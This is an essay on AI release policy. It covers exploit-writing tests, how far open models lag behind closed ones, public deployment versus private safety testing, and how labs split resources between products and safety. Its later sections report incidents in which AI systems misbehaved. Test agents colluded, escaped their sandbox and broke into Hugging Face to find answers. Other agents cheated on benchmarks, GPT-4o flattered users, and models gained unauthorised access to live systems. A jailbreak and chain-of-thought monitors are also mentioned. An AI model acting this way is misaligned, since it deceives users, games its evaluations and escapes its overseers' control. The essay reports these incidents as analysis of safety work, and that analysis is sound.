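The difference in exploit writing is much clearer. CAISI and AISI tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The most capable models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, which is the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did this for none of them.

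Withholding Mythos Preview probably hindered attackers more than defenders who were looking for flaws, because they already had good tools. Working exploits do help defenders confirm that a suspected flaw is real, however. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that Mythos helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Without it, a small software project may have to check many more false alarms by hand.

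The effect of restricting access also depends on the attacker's skill. One person told Insurance Journal that Mythos could find more flaws from a weaker prompt, while earlier models needed detailed, complicated instructions. If that is right, restricting Mythos hinders unskilled attackers most, because a government's hackers can write those instructions themselves and get more out of an older model.

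### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months since January 2026 on Epoch's general index of AI ability, slightly more than when Epoch last measured the lag in October 2025. For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

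Models improve a lot in four to seven months. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. At that rate, open models that lag the best closed models by four months can handle tasks about 55% as long, and those that lag by seven months can handle tasks about 36% as long.

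Other tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model reaching the same score on a benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a current lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. The authors suspect that developers of open models train on public questions or very similar ones. If so, a criminal who downloads a model may find it less useful than its public scores suggest. The authors add that some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests.

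These estimates all measure how old the best closed model was when an open model matched it. Defenders want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which can differ a lot from past lags after a sudden jump in ability. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. If open models continue to follow the trend four to seven months behind, they will match Mythos Preview eleven to fourteen months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. This projection is rough because the trend itself may have sped up.

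Kimi K3's results show why a single date can mislead. Its developer was due to publish the weights less than four months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The model could break into a weakly defended network in one attempt out of ten, but it was nowhere near able to write the most serious browser exploits. An attacker who wanted to rob a weakly defended small business would therefore have had a much shorter wait for a free model than one who wanted to take over phones through their browsers.

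### What a few months are worth

Suppose that a model has found a large number of flaws, and that engineers fix half of those remaining every three months. The share left after t months is

0.5^(t/3).

Nobody has measured the real rate across the world's software, so the table also gives a slower rate. Two months is about the time between Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview and publicly releasing Fable 5. Four months is Epoch's lag, seven is the top of AISI's range, and fourteen is the top of the projection for Mythos Preview.

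| Head start | Flaws left if engineers fix half every 3 months | Flaws left if they fix half every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 63% | 79% |
| 4 months | 40% | 63% |
| 7 months | 20% | 45% |
| 14 months | 4% | 20% |

At the faster rate, a four-month head start removes 60% of the flaws, and three more months remove another 20%. Real repairs would probably slow down more than this, because some machines run software that nobody maintains anymore. If nobody ever fixes 10% of the flaws, 28% remain after seven months instead of 20%.

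The share of flaws left can make a network look safer than it is. If a hospital starts with ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and each has an independent 20% chance of remaining after seven months, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

After fourteen months it is about 33%. A short restriction gives a hospital like this little protection, but it helps the developer of a program with a single serious flaw a lot. The hospital can improve its chances by fixing the most exposed flaws first and dividing its network so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker access to all of it.

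Doubling the speed of repairs reduces the number of remaining flaws as much as doubling the length of a restriction. If engineers fixed half the flaws every six weeks instead of every three months, they would have as few left after three and a half months as they would otherwise have after seven. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) therefore argues that governments should put their effort into repairs. It cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models lag by six to nine months, and predicts a freely available equivalent of Mythos within a year. On this view, restricting access wastes the time left to prepare.

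The last step doesn't follow, because a restriction provides that time. Project Glasswing combined restricted access with money and tools for repairs, so restriction and repair need not compete. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its better point is that governments may treat the restriction as the solution. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks. A restriction will help much less if the people who are supposed to use the extra time have lost their jobs.

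### How a head start could end early

A rival might release a comparable model, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-5.5. Someone might also find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a public model's safeguards. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Amazon told White House officials that it had found one. The government then issued its order blocking foreign users.

If someone stole a model's weights, the lab's head start would end at once, and the lab might not know. Distillation is slower, but a competitor can do it through ordinary accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers an allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, and suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits. That would make sense if the public versions of Claude refused to write exploits, since Moonshot would have had few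 examples to train on. Restricting a specific ability might then extend the lab's head start in that ability, even while competitors copy the rest of the model. The evidence is thin, though, because Moonshot could also have neglected exploit writing for ordinary reasons.

Publishing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new code and work out what was wrong. A hospital that installs the patch is safe from that flaw, but one that waits until the next quarter may face attackers who have just learned about it. For the hospital that waits, the head start from restricting access to the model can end on the day the patch comes out, even if the model stays restricted.

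### Biology

AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other abilities. Biology differs because an attacker who wants to spread a disease has to make the pathogen in a laboratory, and good instructions may not be enough to do that.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices carry out a series of laboratory tasks. Some of the 153 participants could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, four people completed it with AI and five without.

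The comparison with internet users makes this a rare direct test of marginal risk. It suggests that the models of the time did not turn many novices into capable virologists. But with so few successes, AI could have lowered the completion rate by about nine percentage points or raised it by about six, nearly doubling it. The trial is therefore better evidence that the practical work is hard than that AI makes no difference to it.

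The models also dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much late-2026 models would help. In cybersecurity, a test from that period would now be out of date. AISI says no model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. Biology may not change as quickly, since better reasoning in a model doesn't give a beginner manual skill. Still, a better model could notice mistakes from a photograph or suggest an easier method. The trial tested novices, and someone with laboratory training who lacks one piece of knowledge might gain much more.

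If a model did give people a dangerous biological ability, a head start of a few months would help defenders less than it would in cybersecurity. Amodei expects a defence against a new virus to take years. If he is right, a restriction of a few months would have some value because it would postpone the danger, but it would not give defenders enough time to remove it. A lab therefore has a stronger reason to withhold such an ability for years, and never to publish weights that contain it, if the ability is real. Hong and colleagues' result does not settle whether current models provide such an ability.

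### Recorded misuse

People have already misused models that anyone could sign up for. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the first such campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. Booz Allen also mentions reports that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious.

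The 2025 campaign is a counterexample to Krikorian's claim that the people Amodei fears were never customers. The attackers chose a hosted American model, which let Anthropic see what they were doing. But the campaign doesn't show how much a restriction would have prevented, because the group might have carried it out with an open model, more slowly or with more people.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. It also mentions allegations that people had used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids. If that happened, Meta had no technical means of stopping it.

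Labs mostly can't see misuse of downloaded models, and a victim who finds an intruder in a network may be unable to tell whether the intruder used a model, or which one. Comparing known cases of misuse would therefore be a mistake, because it would make hosted models look more dangerous than open ones even if the opposite is true.

The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch, some sceptics argued that it had, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that these comparisons often used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards, and attackers had only had it for seven weeks when Epoch published its analysis, so a gang that had broken into a hospital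 by then might not yet have demanded a ransom.

### Defenders without access

Restrictions and safeguards have also kept models from people with good reasons to use them. The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders along with everyone else. Before that, according to Stimson, Fable 5 had passed requests that seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A hospital's IT worker could still get help, but not from the model the largest software companies were using.

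How much such a person loses depends on what other tools are available, as it does for an attacker. Older models are already good at finding flaws, so the IT worker can probably still find many of the hospital's. The loss is greater if the hospital needs a working exploit to persuade a supplier that a flaw is serious, or if it is under attack and has no time to deal with a classifier blocking its requests.

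Hugging Face was in that position in July and used a Chinese open-weight model to get around the refusals. Anyone planning another attack could download the same model.

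## Does public use help safety research?

A lab may want to restrict access to a model so that its safety team can work on it undisturbed, even if the restriction does little to stop criminals. OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the assumption that some faults appear only when ordinary people use a model, so delaying release delays finding them. Supporters of either approach can cite an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

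### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea a user had and went along with delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that the model wrote affirmations about hunger when asked by a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

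OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Automated tests of its skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some in-house experts who had tried the model said that it felt slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the good test results despite the experts' impressions, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

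The way OpenAI trained the update helps explain why the A/B test was misleading. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the buttons, which was whether users were pleased. A model trained to please people can do well on such a test even if it has other serious faults, and including more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

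Supporters of broad access can point out that within days the public exposed a fault that every formal test had missed. Because OpenAI hosted the model, the company could then withdraw it from everyone. It also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen much less of this a year earlier, and it would have been hard to discover in a laboratory.

Someone who prefers concentrated testing can answer that the experts had noticed a problem and OpenAI overruled them. The flattery was common enough that a few hundred volunteers who knew what to look for would probably have found it, without millions of users. OpenAI has since said it may add an opt-in trial before some launches. It also decided to add tests for sycophancy, and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. These changes all improve testing before release,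 and OpenAI learned it needed them from a public release in which the model encouraged the delusions of people who had not agreed to be part of a test.

For this particular fault, the second reading is more convincing. Public use has a clearer advantage when a fault is rare. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in one conversation in 100,000. A team that reads 1,000 test conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing it happen even once:

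1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a million conversations with the public would contain about ten cases. But somebody has to recognise a case and report it, and a person who wanted to hear that their plan was brilliant may not complain when the model says so. This way of finding faults is also unacceptable for the worst failures, because if one conversation in a billion helps somebody build a weapon, the public discovers the fault only when the weapon is built.

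Labs are trying to find more of these faults before launch. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described "abstractive red-teaming", which searches for categories of request that reliably make a model behave out of character. For the GPT-4o update, one such category might have been requests for encouragement with a bad idea. The method could reduce the need to learn from the public, but only for kinds of behaviour that the researchers already know are wrong.

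### What outside researchers need

Millions of people chatting with a model can reveal what it does, but they usually can't find out why. Researchers who want to explain a fault need other kinds of access, as work on emergent misalignment illustrates. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on something narrow makes it misbehave broadly. For example, someone might train Kestrel on thousands of examples of deliberately insecure code and find that it then gives cruel answers to questions about marriage.

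Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why the damage spreads and why it affects some questions more than others. They varied the schedule of the narrow training to see whether the model could learn the task equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a question. Activations recorded before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The training shifted the activations in fairly similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions, which may partly explain why the misbehaviour spreads.

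If the prediction also works on larger models, a lab could use it to decide which questions to test most carefully after each round of training. But this research required more access than a chat page provides. A hosted fine-tuning service would have been enough to produce the misbehaviour and count the bad answers, but reading the activations requires either the weights or a lab's cooperation.

Broad access therefore helps outside research less than its supporters sometimes suggest, unless it includes open weights. Using Kestrel does not by itself give people the means to explain its behaviour, no matter how many of them use it.

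### Automated alignment researchers

Some of the best evidence for concentrated work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked its scores and tried again.

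Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. If a model's score on a benchmark was B before training and S afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the safety gap that the method closed is

(S − B) / (1 − B).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which rewards balanced improvement. With two benchmarks, closing half of each gap gives a mean of 50%, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other gives only 30%.

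According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The study also included 28 human researchers, each of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no detectable difference.

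Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen their idea's first result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six humans' ideas closed 20%. But Anthropic writes that the agents' best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

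The check on general abilities was also fairly weak. It usually rejected a method only if the method lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 points out of 100. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Users would probably notice some of the losses the check allowed.

Even with these caveats, the agents did in two days what might take a human team weeks, and they did it without any customers. But they also relied heavily on openly available work. They trained models that anyone can download and used public benchmarks. In one experiment on sycophancy, removing the literature review reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29% to 21%, though each figure comes from a single run. Anthropic has released the software, and an agent costs about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 plus the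 price of the chips, so a university could repeat most of the study.

One experiment did need a lab, because it used an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, spent about 60 hours devising training data for it. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this approach keeps working, a lab could correct many known faults in each new model before anyone outside uses it.

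Agents that work by improving a benchmark score can fix only faults that somebody has already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues therefore list new and rare failures as a weakness of the approach. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was partly a new failure. OpenAI could have used one of the study's sycophancy benchmarks, which dates from 2023. But the study defines sycophancy as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, which doesn't cover some of what GPT-4o did, such as encouraging impulsive decisions. Somebody had to notice that behaviour before anyone could write a test for it, and users are often well placed to notice.

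The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, usually by running the same model again to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

Cheating on a test had much worse consequences at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was measuring how well several models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards the models would need. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Some then got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies, mainly to look for answers to the test.

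Much of this began with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding an answer that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted, because they wrongly believed the program required more. Others saw what was happening and refused to take part.

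OpenAI had never intended to release the model behind most of the activity, so keeping it from the public did not protect Hugging Face. A restricted release would not have helped either, because the harm came from OpenAI's own testing rather than from a customer.

The public would have got a safer system than the one OpenAI tested, because OpenAI releases its models with instructions, monitoring and other controls, many of which it had left out of these tests. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which weren't running on the original tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

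This makes it hard to learn about such a danger from public use. Customers might use Kestrel for a year without seeing anything alarming because the safeguards work, while the same model misbehaves badly in a test without them. A good public record is evidence about the model and its safeguards together, and reveals much less about the version the lab's own staff use.

The incident also weakens the case for trusting a small group of specialists to notice danger early. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked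 out that its own agents were responsible. As with GPT-4o, the company carried on even though some employees had seen that something was wrong.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools.

Outsiders could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In mid-August, OpenAI gave them a broader set of the agents' transcripts after they pointed out that the earlier data was incomplete. METR wrote that this greatly strengthened the report. Public use would not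 have produced those transcripts, and the investigators had no power to demand them. Placing evaluators permanently inside the labs would make such access depend less on the labs' goodwill.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence set out to release nothing to the public until its work was finished. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started the company that June with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported. It describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab whose first and only product will be a safe superintelligence, and it promises to avoid the distraction of product cycles and insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. It also plans to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so it isn't purely a safety team.

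By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in escaping the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said he had come to think it more important, over the past year, to release AI incrementally and in advance. He thought this might change the company's plans.

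His main reason was that people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine a much more powerful AI from a description. He said that reading an essay about such a system can't compare with seeing it do things. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, governments and the public would want to act, rival companies would cooperate on safety, and developers would become "much more paranoid".

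The usual argument for public use is that users find bugs. Patel made this argument, saying that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever replied that even a lab that built superintelligence without releasing earlier systems would release it gradually, and that the first system might be like a bright student who still has to learn each job. Patel's comparison applies only to failures that people can survive and study.

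Sutskever's argument may not require broad access. If the aim is to make legislators and other developers take AI's power seriously, public demonstrations might achieve much of that, although people probably learn more from using a system themselves. OpenAI did become more cautious after July 2026, as he had predicted, but it was alarmed by a model the public had never used.

Safe Superintelligence can't yet show whether working in private makes AI safer. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that the company released no product and gave no public demonstration in its first two years. Nvidia saw some of its secret research before investing in July 2026, but outside safety researchers had nothing comparable to examine. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that one of the company's investors said in late August that the company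 would launch its first model within days. It adds that other investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, the kind of pressure he had founded the company to avoid.

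## Do products and safety teams compete for the same resources?

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence partly to keep its researchers away from the demands of a product. Most frontier labs do sell their models, and critics think serving customers uses computing power, staff and time that safety teams need. The labs can answer that revenue from customers also funds the safety teams. How much each effect matters depends on how a lab spends that revenue.

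### What a product costs and what it pays for

Suppose the lab that built Kestrel owns 1,000 chips. Its chat page uses 700 and a training run uses the other 300. The safety team wants 100 chips for three weeks to test whether Kestrel behaves differently when its prompts suggest that nobody is watching, so the lab must take chips from the chat page or the training run. The engineers who could build the team's monitoring software may also be busy fixing the chat page. If the launch is two weeks away, the team could still finish the test in time with 150 chips, but more chips don't speed up all safety work. Outside testers need time to get to know a model, and engineers need time to fix the problems the testers find.

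Revenue from paying customers lets a lab buy more chips and hire more engineers, which eases the shortage of both, but it does much less to relieve the pressure of a launch date.

Revenue also helps pay for the frontier models that safety researchers study. OpenAI says that labs like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. It wrote this when announcing a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI said the grant helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. Anthropic promised the partners in Project Glasswing free use of a single model worth up to thirteen times OpenAI's grant, so grants of this size are unlikely to pay for frontier research.

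But this argument supports selling models to somebody, not necessarily to the public. A lab could rely on investors' money or charge a few hundred large companies high prices. Free users strain a lab's resources most directly because they use chips without paying, although some later subscribe.

A successful product can also give a safety team more resources but a smaller share of the company's total. Suppose Kestrel's owner grows from 1,000 chips to 4,000, and safety's share falls from 20% to 8%. The safety team now has 320 chips instead of 200, but the rest of the company has 3,680 instead of 800. The team is better off if making AI safe is no harder than before, but the extra 120 chips may not be enough if the difficulty grows with the power of the models.

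### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). A new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, would try to solve the problem within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, and said this work would be in addition to its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer.

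Leike resigned in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever left. He wrote that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

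Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

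Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Some of the sources thought Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to win the team its share. If they were right, that share depended on office politics as well as the value of the research.

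It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because the promise was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. The percentage also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To illustrate how much the wording matters, let C be the amount of computing that the chips secured by then could do in a year, and suppose hypothetically that OpenAI's total doubled every year afterward.

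| Year | OpenAI's total | Safety's share if it gets 0.2C a year | Safety's share if it gets 0.05C a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 2C | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4C | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 8C | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, safety would get about 5% of OpenAI's computing power on the generous reading of the promise and just over 1% on the less generous one. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the promised computing power in the fourth year, it had not yet broken the promise when it disbanded the team after ten months. But researchers can't plan experiments around chips that may arrive in three years, and OpenAI could have removed the uncertainty by giving the team a schedule.

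Leike blamed products for the company's priorities, but Kahn's report does not establish where the chips went instead. Some may have served ChatGPT's users, and others may have trained the next model. If most went to training, closing ChatGPT to the public would not have helped the team much. Even a lab with no customers has to divide its chips between making AI more capable and making it safer.

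Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by describing a different approach to safety. They wanted less effort on theories about how to control future models and much more on testing the models OpenAI was developing, with "a very tight feedback loop". On this view, moving safety researchers closer to the company's products could make them more useful. They also wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and by that standard a growing safety budget isn't enough if the models' dangers grow faster.

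### Safety under the research department

OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety staff. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company later moved all seven members to other teams. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader.

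The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe senior staff dividing the work by subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain might see them together if the leaders who report to her share enough of what they find.

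Merging safety and research can help a safety team or weaken it. If one executive runs both groups, Kestrel's testers may get early versions of the model and enough chips without negotiating with another department. But if they ask for another month, that executive has to weigh their request against a research schedule she is also responsible for. A separate head of safety could take the disagreement to the chief executive. We can't tell from the reorganisation alone how such disagreements end.

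### When safety delayed products

Safety work interrupted OpenAI's research in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

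OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Customers started getting Astra in early September, so the wait was fairly short. Some safety researchers also had to wait, though OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into its more secure systems first, while many other tasks remained paused.

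The new safeguards also used chips. OpenAI now has classifiers that examine a model's internal activity as it writes each token, and automated investigators that look more closely at anything suspicious. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

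This 20% is a share of the compute that runs the monitored models, unlike the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 chips run monitored models, the monitoring takes about 60 more, or 6% of the lab's total. Much of that compute does little for alignment research. OpenAI also monitors Astra after release, so each new customer adds to the monitoring. The compute a lab uses for safety could therefore rise quickly because its product was popular, without any more going to the people who study how to align the next model.

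Later in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that Altman said had failed internal alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The paper also acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases.

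Holding back a nearly finished model costs more than a short pause in training, because the company has already paid for most of the work and can't yet sell the result. But an assistant that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. If GPT-6.1 Astra had deleted the wrong files from a customer's computer, the customer might have cancelled the subscription. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to wait, so its decision is weak evidence of what it would do about a danger customers couldn't see. Its monitoring of internal training is better evidence, since customers gain nothing directly from it. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, so it had good reason to avoid another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

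Anthropic at first insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, and OpenAI announced its August pause days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. It described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

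In an earlier company-wide push, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. This is unusually clear evidence that products and safety compete for staff, since the same engineers could do either job, and it shows that security can take priority. How much work the move added depends on how long it lasted. Between them, 150 engineers would contribute about six years of work in two weeks, or more than 37 years in three months. Some of this work would have helped the product business anyway, because a more reliable service is easier to sell.

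### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic worried about what would happen if one developer paused for safety while others carried on. This concern is more serious if revenue funds safety work. If Kestrel's owner stops for a year and its rivals don't, its customers may leave, and its safety team may end up with less money and an outdated model to study. That would be a real loss if its rivals were less careful.

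A lab can use this argument against almost any pause. By Amodei's own account, the leading American labs are so close together that one would rarely have a large enough lead for pausing to look safe. A lab might then use its revenue to fund an excellent safety team but always judge it too risky to follow the team's advice to pause.

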